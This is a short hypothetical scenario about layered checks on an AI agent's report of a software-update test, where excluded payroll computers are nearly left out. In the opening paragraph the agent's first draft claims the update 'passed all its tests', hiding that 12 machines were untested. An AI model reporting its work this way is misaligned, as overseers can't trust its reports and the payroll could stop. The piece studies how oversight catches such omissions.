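Suppose an AI agent tests a software update for a company with 200 computers. The test log includes the line "hosts with firmware below 2.1 excluded". Those hosts are the accounts department's 12 older computers, which run the payroll. In its first draft for the office manager, the agent writes, "The update passed all its tests and is ready to install."

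The company's report form has a field for what the tests did not cover, and software copies the line from the log into it. This restores the caveat, but the manager can't interpret it. The model, instructed to keep every exclusion, rewrites the entry in plain language as "Some older hardware was not included," which is true but too vague to act on. A critic with access to the log and the list of computers objects that the sentence doesn't identify the machines. The final version, at the top of the report, reads, "Nobody tried this update on the 12 computers in accounts that run the payroll."

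The manager asks the agent the standard question about when its advice would be wrong. The agent answers that it can't tell whether the 12 older computers in accounts will restart after the update. Company rules require a referral when an untested change could stop the payroll, so she calls an engineer. He tries the update on one of the 12, and it fails to restart. The manager approves the update only for the other 188 computers.

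If the form missed 30% of such caveats and the critic independently missed 40%, only 12% would get past both. But their failures are not independent here, because both depend on the same log. If the agent had never recorded which computers it excluded, the field would have been empty and the critic would have had nothing to compare it with. The manager's best protection would then have been a rule to call the engineer whenever the field was empty.
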